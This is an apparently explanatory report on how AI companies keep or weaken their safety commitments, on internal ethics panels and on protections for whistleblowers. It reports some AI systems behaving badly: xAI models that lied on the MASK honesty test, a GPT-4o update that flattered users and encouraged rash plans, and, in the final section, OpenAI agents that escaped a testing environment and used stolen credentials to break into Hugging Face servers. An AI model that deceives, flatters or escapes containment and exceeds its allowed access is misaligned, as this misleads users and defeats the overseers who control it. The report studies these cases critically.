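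Google's dispute is harder to judge. On 12 February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a mode that gives its Gemini model more time to reason. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on a test of abstract puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for the standard Gemini 3 Pro. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher points out that Google's framework promises new safety evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance".

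The Midas Project asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations for the Deep Think update. Google first replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. It later said that further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new safety document. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along.

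The inference is plausible but unproven, because extra reasoning time can greatly raise a model's score without any change to the underlying model. The rule, as Gallagher quotes it, depends on performance, and the increase on these puzzles was clearly material, so Google's first answer was inadequate whichever model it was using. A promise to evaluate a model isn't necessarily a promise to publish the results, so Google may have followed the rule if its second answer was true, but outsiders could not tell whether it had.

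### A rule not applied

xAI's framework of August 2025 contained an unusually precise limit. According to Gallagher, the company would not release a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models knowingly make false statements under pressure. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that had lied 71.9 per cent of the time.

xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that the risk of losing control is arguably greater, not smaller, when a model acts on its own. Her objection is reasonable, since a programming agent that misreports its work could do damage before anyone notices. An exemption that a company announces only after a model has failed the test also makes the limit almost useless.

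The framework may never have been as strict as Gallagher suggests. The Future of Life Institute's graders found no procedure connecting xAI's thresholds to its release decisions, and called the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

xAI's next disputed model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it makes sense only as a rate of lying, just inside the limit. If the test has 1,000 questions, a score near 50 per cent has a standard error of

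$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 1.6\%,$$

so 49 per cent is statistically indistinguishable from 51. The company had met its limit, but the limit allowed a model to lie on almost every second question.

### Rules rewritten

An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its current policy will find no violation if the company changed the rule before acting against it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, originally required the company to pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic now says only that it would consider a pause, depending partly on its competitors.

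Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, explained the change to TIME by saying that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher reports. His colleague Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

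Kaplan's reason is that if only the most careful company pauses, less careful ones will build the dangerous model anyway, and the careful one will have less influence over what happens next. But every leading company can make the same argument, and a promise to pause is only useful if the company keeps it even when pausing hurts its business. The graders warned of a "collective race to the bottom".

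Karnofsky's reason is that a company running its own tests has a strong motive to read the results generously when a bad result would halt its business. A softer rule may therefore lead to more honest testing. Having someone outside the company judge the results would also reduce the pressure, and a company could do that without giving up the pledge.

The new policy added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months and explain how it decided whether to continue development. Anthropic also committed to some outside reviews. These changes make the company's reasoning easier to check, but the company still decides whether to continue.

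Anthropic had also written a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to satisfy California's law. Gallagher argues that this leaves the detailed policy voluntary, while the legally binding one is vague and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. The claim about safeguards may be too strong, because the appendix to the Future of Life Institute index describes the framework's March 2026 version as requiring mitigations for at least chemical, biological and nuclear threats. But Gallagher's broader point holds, because a company that can choose which of its promises become legally binding has little reason to choose the most demanding ones.

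In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. All three make this conditional on other well-resourced companies, including Chinese ones, stopping at the same time under terms everyone can verify. The companies have not defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it.

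In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI. Google let the contract lapse and published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. It removed the list on 4 February 2025. In a blog post, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and a senior Google colleague, James Manyika, cited a "complex geopolitical landscape" and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

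By May 2026 Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks, although about 600 employees had asked it not to deepen such work. Google says it still supports a consensus that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". This position is much weaker than the old list, because "appropriate" is vague and supporting a consensus does not commit Google to following it. The position may still be defensible, and many people think democracies need such weapons.

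Other companies also relaxed their limits on military use. OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of prohibited uses in January 2024, and Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors that November.

### A limit kept at a cost

Companies do sometimes keep promises that cost them money. Anthropic had worked with American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024, and in July 2025 it won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later demanded a contract that allowed any lawful use of Anthropic's models. On 26 February 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused to drop the company's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

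The Pentagon responded in early March by designating Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never applied to an American company. It ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products from their systems within 180 days. Anthropic sued, alleging that the government was illegally punishing it for what it had said. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon two days after Amodei's refusal, then added wording against domestic surveillance after a public backlash.

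Anthropic kept these limits even though it lost business and a powerful customer turned against it, which is stronger evidence of commitment than published policies. It could have quietly reworded the limits, as it had reworded its pledge to pause earlier that month. Its record of keeping promises is therefore mixed.

The difference may come from how much business each promise put at risk. Anthropic gave up one customer by refusing the Pentagon's terms, while a pause could have stopped its main business. The military limits were also easier to apply, because a contract either allows mass surveillance or it doesn't, while a company has to judge whether a model has reached a dangerous capability. Refusing the contract also brought Anthropic public credit, which probably made the decision easier.

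Anthropic kept its limits, but its models were still used in war. News reports suggested that the American military may have used Claude, Anthropic's model, to choose targets in Iran, and linked it to a strike on a school in Minab that killed many children. As of June 2026 the military was still investigating, and Anthropic had neither confirmed nor denied that Claude was involved. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision.

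If those reports are right, a company's product can contribute to a disaster without the company breaking any limit it has set, and an audit of its promises would still show full compliance.

### From conduct to harm

Audits measure what companies do. They can establish that a company published a policy, tested a model, released it despite a failed test or deleted a pledge, which interviews or questionnaires about intentions can't. A few indicators, such as those on watermarks, also concern products.

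Learning whether a promise changed anything is much harder. Nobody knows what the 16 companies would have done without the White House's request for commitments, and nobody scored them beforehand. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they have done differently because of it. Repeated editions of the AI Safety Index allow some comparison over time, but the latest added two indicators and a new grader, so a small change in a grade may not reflect a change in the company.

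The index also has a "current harms" area, which combines scores on standard safety tests with reports of incidents, such as lawsuits over users' suicides. The Future of Life Institute warns that this probably understates the harm, because many harms are difficult to measure or to trace to one company. Counting incidents would not solve the problem, because a company whose users have tripled may cause more total harm even if each conversation has become safer.

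Frontier safety frameworks are especially hard to evaluate because they are meant to prevent catastrophes, which are rare. Suppose that without a framework, each company has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing one, and that a good framework halves this. The chance that nine companies get through ten years with no catastrophe is then

$$0.99^{90} \approx 40\% \quad \text{without frameworks, and} \quad 0.995^{90} \approx 64\% \quad \text{with them.}$$

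If the frameworks had halved the risk of a disaster, a decade without one would be only about 1.6 times as likely as if they had done nothing. The incident reports that California now requires could be more informative, because smaller failures and near misses happen more often. Researchers would still need to know how many incidents companies had missed or not reported.

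## Case reports: ethics and safety panels inside companies

Auditors who compare promises with published documents seldom learn who inside a company approved a risky decision, or whether anyone advised against it. These details have come out in a few cases through resignations, leaks or a company's own apology. At Axon, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft, reviewers had a chance to prevent a problem, but they missed it, approved it or failed to persuade their superiors. All four companies changed course within days or weeks of the problem becoming public.

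The well-known cases are a poor guide to how often internal panels fail, because a panel that stops a bad product rarely makes the news. These cases therefore don't show that panels are useless or that only bad publicity works.

### Axon's outside board

Axon sells Taser stun guns and body cameras to police forces. In 2018 it set up a board of outside experts in fields such as computer science, law and policing to advise it on new AI products. According to the board's *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), it could not approve or block anything, but Axon's engineers gave detailed answers to its members' detailed questions. Axon also promised to involve members at the earliest stage of a new product, and offered each of them $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings.

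More than 40 civil rights, technology and privacy groups wrote to Axon's board with their concerns before it first met, Fortune (2018) reported. Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates whom Axon invited to join declined, some because members had to sign confidentiality agreements.

In June 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for body cameras. It said the technology should be far more accurate, and work equally well across races and genders, before anyone deployed it. It also asked Axon to commit to not developing face-matching products. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, agreed only that the company would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", Complex reported.

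An advisory panel persuaded Axon to hold back a product. Axon may not have had much to sell, though, since Smith acknowledged that the technology had limitations on body cameras.

The restraint lasted about six years. The Edmonton Police Service's *Police begin Proof of Concept testing of Facial Recognition* (2025) announced a limited trial of Axon cameras with face recognition in December 2025. Smith called it "early-stage field research" and not a product launch, according to an Associated Press story in the Daily Herald. Barry Friedman, a former chair of the board, objected that Axon was going ahead without enough public debate, testing and expert scrutiny. Face recognition has become more accurate since 2019, which may answer part of the board's objection. But greater accuracy doesn't meet the board's other condition, that no jurisdiction should adopt the technology without an open democratic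 process.

Friedman had left the board in 2022 over a different product, a drone armed with a Taser. The board had studied the idea for more than a year, according to The Markup (2023). Axon proposed a narrow pilot in which police would use the drone only when it might let them avoid firing a gun. The board voted 8–4 against the pilot and specified the controls it would want if Axon went ahead anyway.

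A few weeks later, on 2 June 2022, Axon announced a much larger plan to station Taser drones in schools and other public places, along with surveillance cameras that streamed live video. Nine days earlier, a gunman had killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The board had never considered the drones as an answer to mass shootings, and its members had pleaded with Axon to hold back the announcement.

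Nine members of Axon's AI Ethics Board resigned on 6 June 2022. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they wrote that they had always known their role was advisory, and that Axon had rejected their advice before. But this time, they said, the company had bypassed its commitment to consult them and ignored years of warnings about constant surveillance.

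Axon paused the project. Smith had said only the week before that he was going ahead with it (MPR News, *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*, 2022), so the outcry probably changed his mind. The resignations and the wider criticism came too close together to separate their effects.

Resigning was the strongest action the members could take, but they could take it only once. Those who resigned also lost insight into Axon's plans, which they had considered one of the main benefits of serving. They could no longer influence the company in the way they credited the board with doing earlier, such as by getting Axon to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media. Axon later bought a maker of military drones.

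Google dissolved its outside council before it gave any advice. The company announced the council's eight members on 26 March 2019 and disbanded it on 4 April, after more than 2,000 employees signed a petition against the appointment of the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Axon's board also faced protests at the start, but it lasted long enough to build a record. Axon appointed the original members, but they suggested later recruits themselves, which gave them some independence from the company.

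### Meta's chatbot standards

Axon overrode its reviewers' objections, but Meta's reviewers approved the company's standards for its chatbots. In August 2025 the news agency Reuters revealed an internal document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which defined acceptable behaviour for Meta's chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It allowed them to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, generate false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards, according to the Reuters story as published by Global News.

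eWeek's *Meta AI Allowed ‘Romantic or Sensual’ Chats With Children* explains that the document was 200 pages long and that an "acceptable" answer did not have to be "ideal or even preferable". This may partly explain why the passage stayed in. A reviewer who asks only whether the company can tolerate an answer may approve one that nobody would defend in public.

Habits Meta formed over years of deciding which users' posts to leave up may also have played a part. In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling content and one that produces the content itself. A rule that makes sense for moderating users' posts can be much too lenient for a chatbot that speaks for the company.

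Meta has since said that including the passage about children was an error, as Senator Edward Markey noted in a letter to the company. But several departments had approved the document, so the mistake wasn't only its author's. Either the reviewers read the passage and accepted it, or they signed without reading it closely, perhaps because each department assumed another had checked. If they accepted it, Meta needed reviewers with better judgement, or someone whose job was to represent children's interests. If they hadn't read it closely, shorter documents and a named person responsible for each section might have been enough.

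Meta removed the passages on flirting and romantic role play with children after Reuters asked about them. The day after the story appeared, Senator Josh Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, demanded that the company preserve its records and complained that it had retracted the rules only once they "came to light". The standards are evidence of what Meta's staff were willing to accept, but not of how often a chatbot said such things to a child.

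### OpenAI's over-flattering model

Some reviewers at OpenAI noticed a problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, but could not prove it. The company released it on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

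Before a release, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and experienced employees spent time talking to it. Separate safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version.

The automated tests generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test before release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published rules for its models explicitly discourage it. The company chose the favourable results over its testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

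The user trial results were weaker evidence for the update than they seemed. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and then relied on users' approval to judge it. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well in such a trial, whether or not it is good for them.

The testers' unease was also weak evidence, but it may still have justified a delay. Suppose that 10 of every 200 updates have a serious behaviour problem, and that testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of the bad updates and 10 per cent of the good ones. They would then raise doubts about 6 bad updates and 19 good ones, so the chance that a doubtful update is bad would be

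$$\frac{6}{6 + 19} = 24\%.$$

On these invented figures, the company should wait and investigate each doubtful update, even though holding it back would be a mistake about three times in four. Delaying a personality change by a week does little harm, while a bad update can reach hundreds of millions of people, some of whom ask ChatGPT for advice in a crisis.

OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the effect, and began restoring the previous version the next day. It promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even without exact measurements, and to add tests for sycophancy. Its account leaves out who decided to release the new version and how many testers had doubts. Outsiders would also struggle to verify the promise, since a launch that OpenAI blocks under the new rule may never become public.

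### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI

OpenAI's safety panels have more power than the employees who tested GPT-4o, but the panels deal with severe risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, recommends which safeguards a model needs. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the leadership's decisions. The hierarchy in the 2023 version was similar. The chief executive appointed the group's members for a year at a time and could override them, and the board could overrule the chief executive, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*.

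The committee has formal authority to act on safety concerns. In September 2024, Jay Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that the committee could delay a launch over such concerns. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, has examined the agreements under which OpenAI later restructured. The committee now belongs to the nonprofit that oversees the company, and it can require the company to reduce a risk. The nonprofit can also remove the company's directors, and the company must consider only its mission in decisions about safety and security.

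The advisory group has little formal power, because the executives it advises can reject its advice. Its influence depends on whether the committee hears about a disagreement and is willing to act on it. Directors also rely on employees for test results and warnings. In August 2026 OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team, which had monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Two months later OpenAI fired three safety researchers in a dispute over sensitive information. The new arrangement may work as well, but the committee could find it harder to get an independent view if no employee works mainly on catastrophic risk.

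Another sycophantic update would probably still fall outside these panels' remit. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European law, covers "harmful manipulation". But its examples are political, such as election interference and influence operations, and OpenAI describes its approach to this risk as exploratory. Like California's law, the framework mainly concerns catastrophes. The harm from a chatbot that encourages anxious users one at a time is unlikely to count as a catastrophe, even if the total is large.

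### Microsoft's two reviews

Microsoft's panels examined a customer's conduct rather than a new product. The company sells software and cloud services to Israel's defence ministry, including storage and computing power rented through Azure. After press reports and employee protests about the war in Gaza, Microsoft carried out an internal review and hired an outside firm to gather more facts. The reviewers interviewed dozens of employees and read documents. In May 2025 the company announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza (Microsoft, 2025).

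In the same statement, Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on cloud services from other providers. Its finding of "no evidence" therefore fell far short of showing that no harm had occurred.

On 6 August the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of Palestinian civilians. Microsoft's terms of service prohibit this use. The company hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a new review, and on 25 September it disabled some of the Israeli defense ministry's storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the evidence supported parts of the report. He thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft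 could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

The later investigators relied on Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents and emails, again without opening the customer's files. They found evidence about the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. The *Guardian* had reported that the unit began storing calls in 2022, so much of this evidence was probably already in Microsoft's records during the earlier review, when nobody knew exactly what to look for. The press supplied a specific allegation, with a place and a type of data, that investigators could check against bills and emails.

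Local managers may also have kept information from headquarters. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites an Israeli newspaper's report that Microsoft investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open about the ministry's use of its systems. The subsidiary's head left in May 2026. If the report is right, an internal panel that relied on these managers' answers could easily have reached the wrong conclusion in good faith.

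Microsoft's decision enforced its rules, but there is no good evidence that it reduced harm to the people under surveillance. The military unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the *Guardian*'s article, weeks before Microsoft disabled the services. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud, according to a *Guardian* report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

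Human rights groups, including the EFF, asked Microsoft in May 2026 to publish its findings. The following month, Microsoft released a short public account, *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which said that Covington's findings had not changed. Microsoft promised stricter checks before national security contracts, periodic reviews as circumstances change, and better guidance for staff. It had already added a channel for employees to report suspected misuse of its technology anonymously. This could help with the problem the earlier reviewers had, because an employee who knows where to look can now report to Microsoft instead of a newspaper.

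### Independence, information, power and pressure

The table compares the four cases. The last column measures time from when outsiders learned of the problem or a journalist asked the company about it.

| Case | Reviewers | Information they had | Formal power | Time until the company acted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Axon's drones | Outside experts | A year of study, but little say in the final plan | Advice only | 4 days at most |
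| Meta's standards | Employees, including the chief ethicist | The whole document | Approval | Under two weeks |
| GPT-4o | Employees | The model itself | Advice only | 2 days to the first fix |
| Microsoft and Israel | Employees and outside firms | Business records and interviews, not the customer's data | Findings for management | 50 days |

A lack of information explains only the Microsoft case well. The other reviewers had seen the product, the plan or the text. More access would not have changed the outcome at Axon, where an executive had made up his mind, or at Meta, where reviewers were willing to approve what they read.

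More power would have helped at Axon and OpenAI, where people had doubts but could not delay a decision, though it would have made no difference at Meta. A veto helps only if the panel sees the problem and is willing to annoy colleagues by using it. Employees risk more by doing so than outsiders do. Axon's panel members had other careers and could resign with a public statement, while a tester at OpenAI would have risked losing their job because of a feeling that something was wrong.

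An outside panel can speak more freely than employees, but it depends on them to notice most problems. Axon's outside ethics board met in full only twice a year and could not examine every product. It therefore urged the company to give engineers and product managers their own checklists, so that someone would raise ethical questions before a plan reached the board.

Public pressure was fast in all four cases, but it works best on problems that outsiders can recognise. Anyone could see that GPT-4o was flattering them, and nobody needed technical training to object to armed drones in schools. But few outsiders could tell whether a company had properly tested a model's ability to help make a biological weapon, and they might learn of a mistake only after a disaster. For these risks, a company can't count on public criticism to correct its panel in time, so the panel needs the power to delay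 a release.

### The successes that stay secret

The public often does not learn when a panel has succeeded. Under Axon's confidentiality agreements, board members could freely discuss a product once it was released, but not one that never reached the market. If they talked the company out of a terrible idea early on, they generally could not say so. Their advice on face recognition is public only because Axon let them publish it.

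Publicity can therefore make a good panel look as bad as a useless one. Suppose that one company's staff propose 20 harmful products and its panel stops 15 of them. At another company, staff propose only five, and the panel stops none. Both companies release five harmful products. If journalists uncover 40 per cent of them, the number of scandals at each company is

$$20 \times (1 - 0.75) \times 0.4 = 2 \quad \text{and} \quad 5 \times (1 - 0) \times 0.4 = 2.$$

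One panel prevented three-quarters of the harmful products and the other prevented nothing, but a newspaper reader would see two scandals at each company.

Hidden failures distort the record in the opposite direction. Meta's standards might have stayed in force much longer if Reuters had not obtained them, and other companies may have similar documents that nobody has leaked. Companies also have a reason to announce the refusals that make them look good. Nobody can use these cases to estimate how often panels work without knowing how many successes and failures remain secret.

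Figures from companies could help, but only if they cover results. Microsoft has disclosed that it gave Israel's government limited emergency support to help rescue hostages after the attacks of 7 October 2023, approving some requests and denying others. It gave no numbers and did not describe the requests it denied. The denials suggest that someone was exercising judgement, but an outsider can't tell whether Microsoft turned down half the requests or two minor ones, or whether its decisions were right.

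Even a precise refusal rate would be hard to interpret. If a company reviewed 300 sensitive projects and refused three, its panel might be lax, or it might be so effective that staff have learned its standards and no longer propose projects it would reject. A high refusal rate could likewise result from strict reviewers or reckless product teams.

Companies could make such figures more useful by publishing how many projects their panels changed, delayed or refused, with a short reason for each, and how many times managers overruled the panel. An outside auditor could then check a random sample of the files, including those on abandoned projects, without revealing trade secrets. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could include some of this work for frontier safety frameworks, though not for most everyday products. Companies with outside boards could also let confidentiality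 agreements on abandoned products expire after a few years, so that members could describe what they had prevented.

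## Case reports: employees who raised concerns

Under the ACM Code, developers should report anything that endangers the public and consider whistleblowing if their superiors do nothing. Developers at AI companies who do this have only partial legal protection. Some reports have led to product changes, most visibly after the employee went to the press. In the best-documented recent case, executives received an accurate warning months before an accident and did not act on it.

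### Where an employee can take a concern

Most people start with their manager, who can often fix a problem quickly but may also be responsible for the deadline that caused it. About three-quarters of the people the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has rewarded for tips first raised the matter inside their company.

Many companies also have a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. In Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI pointed to its "integrity hotline" and to a safety committee led by board members. Anonymity is hard to preserve in AI development because a report detailed enough to investigate may describe a test that only four people ran. A board can overrule executives but depends on them for most of its information.

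Outside the company, a regulator can demand documents, but usually only if the company may have broken a law. Journalists have no such power, but they can act within days. Employees take the greatest legal risk when they talk to journalists, because they have usually signed confidentiality agreements.

AI companies have recently begun inviting independent evaluators to examine their models, and safety staff talk to these evaluators as part of their jobs. Nobody has clearly settled how much staff may tell them, and that question became central to the dismissals at OpenAI in 2026.

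### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that they had agreed to this. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned as pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left without signing, said the equity at risk was about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

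Vox exposed the terms that month. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he had not known about the equity provision, but Vox then published company documents containing similar provisions with his signature on them. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, but the threat was enough to keep people quiet. The lack of public complaints from people who left before 2024 is therefore poor evidence that they had no concerns.

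OpenAI released most former staff from their promise not to disparage the company. That summer Altman announced that OpenAI had also removed the non-disparagement clauses and its power to cancel vested equity, according to a news report reproduced by CapEdge. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan still pressed him on the subject in a letter soon afterwards.

Anonymous whistleblowers also complained to the SEC about OpenAI's employment agreements. Whistleblower Network News describes the concern that these agreements had discouraged staff from reporting risks to regulators. Federal rules prohibit discouraging reports of possible securities law violations. In a letter from the Office of Sen. Schatz, five senators asked OpenAI to describe its policies against retaliation and its reporting channels, including "to whom those channels report".

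In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which VentureBeat printed in full. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

- not to enforce agreements that prevent criticism about risks
- to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
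- to support a culture of open criticism
- not to retaliate against staff who go public with confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the letter's signatories called the company reckless but gave few details. This is a fair criticism of the letter as evidence about OpenAI's safety, but people who believe a contract forbids them to give details are unlikely to give many.

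In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. Staff may report to a manager, human resources, the legal department or government agencies, or anonymously to the hotline, and the policy prohibits retaliation. It does not include the letter's fourth commitment, so an employee who discloses confidential information to the public can still be fired, even if every internal channel has failed.

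### Published policies and how the index rates them

In July 2025, OpenAI was still the only one of six leading AI companies with a published whistleblowing policy. The Future of Life Institute has since pressed for more disclosure through its AI Safety Index. In the Summer 2026 edition, 16 of the 34 survey questions were about whistleblowing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey.

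The index has separate indicators for whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The last comes closest to measuring conduct, which can fall short of the policy. For example, the institute rated the quality of Meta's policy as reasonable, but found that Meta had undermined it by "active enforcement of a non-disparagement agreement" and by suppressing dissent in other ways.

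The best-known example of such enforcement concerns Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook who published a critical memoir in March 2025. Meta obtained an emergency order from an arbitrator that stopped her from promoting the book, on the grounds that her severance agreement barred her from disparaging the company. The arbitrator did not find in that order that anything in the book was false. She still testified to a Senate subcommittee that April. Her case had little to do with AI safety, but Meta's AI developers could reasonably conclude that the company would enforce such an agreement against them too.

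The institute found no clear whistleblowing channel at Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or DeepSeek and recommended that all three publish a policy. The lack of reported retaliation at some of these companies might mean that they treat critics well, or that their staff have nowhere to complain and are afraid to go to the press.

One of the index's seven graders, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had endorsed the 2024 letter, so the panel was not neutral about how much protection employees should have. However, the enforcement against Wynn-Williams is documented independently of the graders' views.

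### Why reporting a danger differs from reporting a crime

American whistleblower law mostly protects people who report violations of the law. California, for example, forbids employers to punish staff for telling the authorities or a superior about what they reasonably believe is a violation. This works well for fraud but badly for AI, because a company can legally train a model that its own researchers consider dangerous, or cut the time for testing from six weeks to one. The signatories of the 2024 letter argued that the usual protections concern illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

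California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, closes part of the gap. It protects employees who report company activities that they have reasonable cause to believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, even if those activities are legal. It also protects reports that the company has violated the Act. The company may not retaliate or make staff sign contracts that prevent such reports.

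Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors at least quarterly. An employee who sues has to show that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. This rule helps employees considerably, because employers rarely record that they fired someone for complaining.

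The protection has three limits. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a danger may not qualify. It applies only to reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar safety role who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Reports to journalists and independent evaluators are not covered. The danger must also be catastrophic under the Act's narrow definition, which excludes most harms from everyday products.

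The table applies these rules to four invented reports that a safety researcher at a large company might make to California's Attorney General.

| What the researcher reports | Protected as a report of illegality | Protected as a report of catastrophic danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company hid a critical safety incident from the state | Yes | Possibly |
| It skipped a test that its published framework requires | Yes, since 2026 | Possibly |
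| It follows its framework, but a model could soon help someone release a pathogen | Probably not | Yes |
| A chatbot update encourages anxious users to make rash decisions | Probably not | No |

The second row changed because SB 53 made it illegal for a company to break its own framework. As a result, the more detailed the framework, the more employees can safely report. The case in the fourth row resembles the update that made GPT-4o too agreeable. An employee who had reported that problem would have had little protection.

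The European Union still protects only reports of illegal conduct, but it has made more dangerous conduct illegal. Its Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and is due to cover breaches of the AI Act from 2 August 2026. The Act requires makers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee who reports that a company ignored such a risk is reporting a breach. The European Commission's AI Office opened a secure channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

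The directive also covers contractors and former staff. It can protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the danger is imminent. But it works through member states' laws, so it would probably give little protection to a researcher fired in San Francisco.

US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, and members of both parties sponsored a companion bill in the House. The act would have given nationwide protection to reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the danger fell short of a catastrophe. It does not appear to have become law. In October 2026 members of Congress were still asking OpenAI to voluntarily promise not to fire whistleblowers.

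### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. They had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August.

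About five weeks later, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact at the company, Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). After the *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures.

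On 8 October the researchers published a four-page letter denying this, addressed to the company's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct*, 2026). OpenAI replied the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

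| | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason for the dismissals | A pattern of policy violations | Putting safety before the company's near-term interests |
| Sharing information | They mishandled sensitive information | They shared nothing confidential with outsiders |
| Link to safety work | None | Korbak was told that the reason was how he communicated with METR |
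| Published support | Statements without specifics | Their letter and their own recollections |

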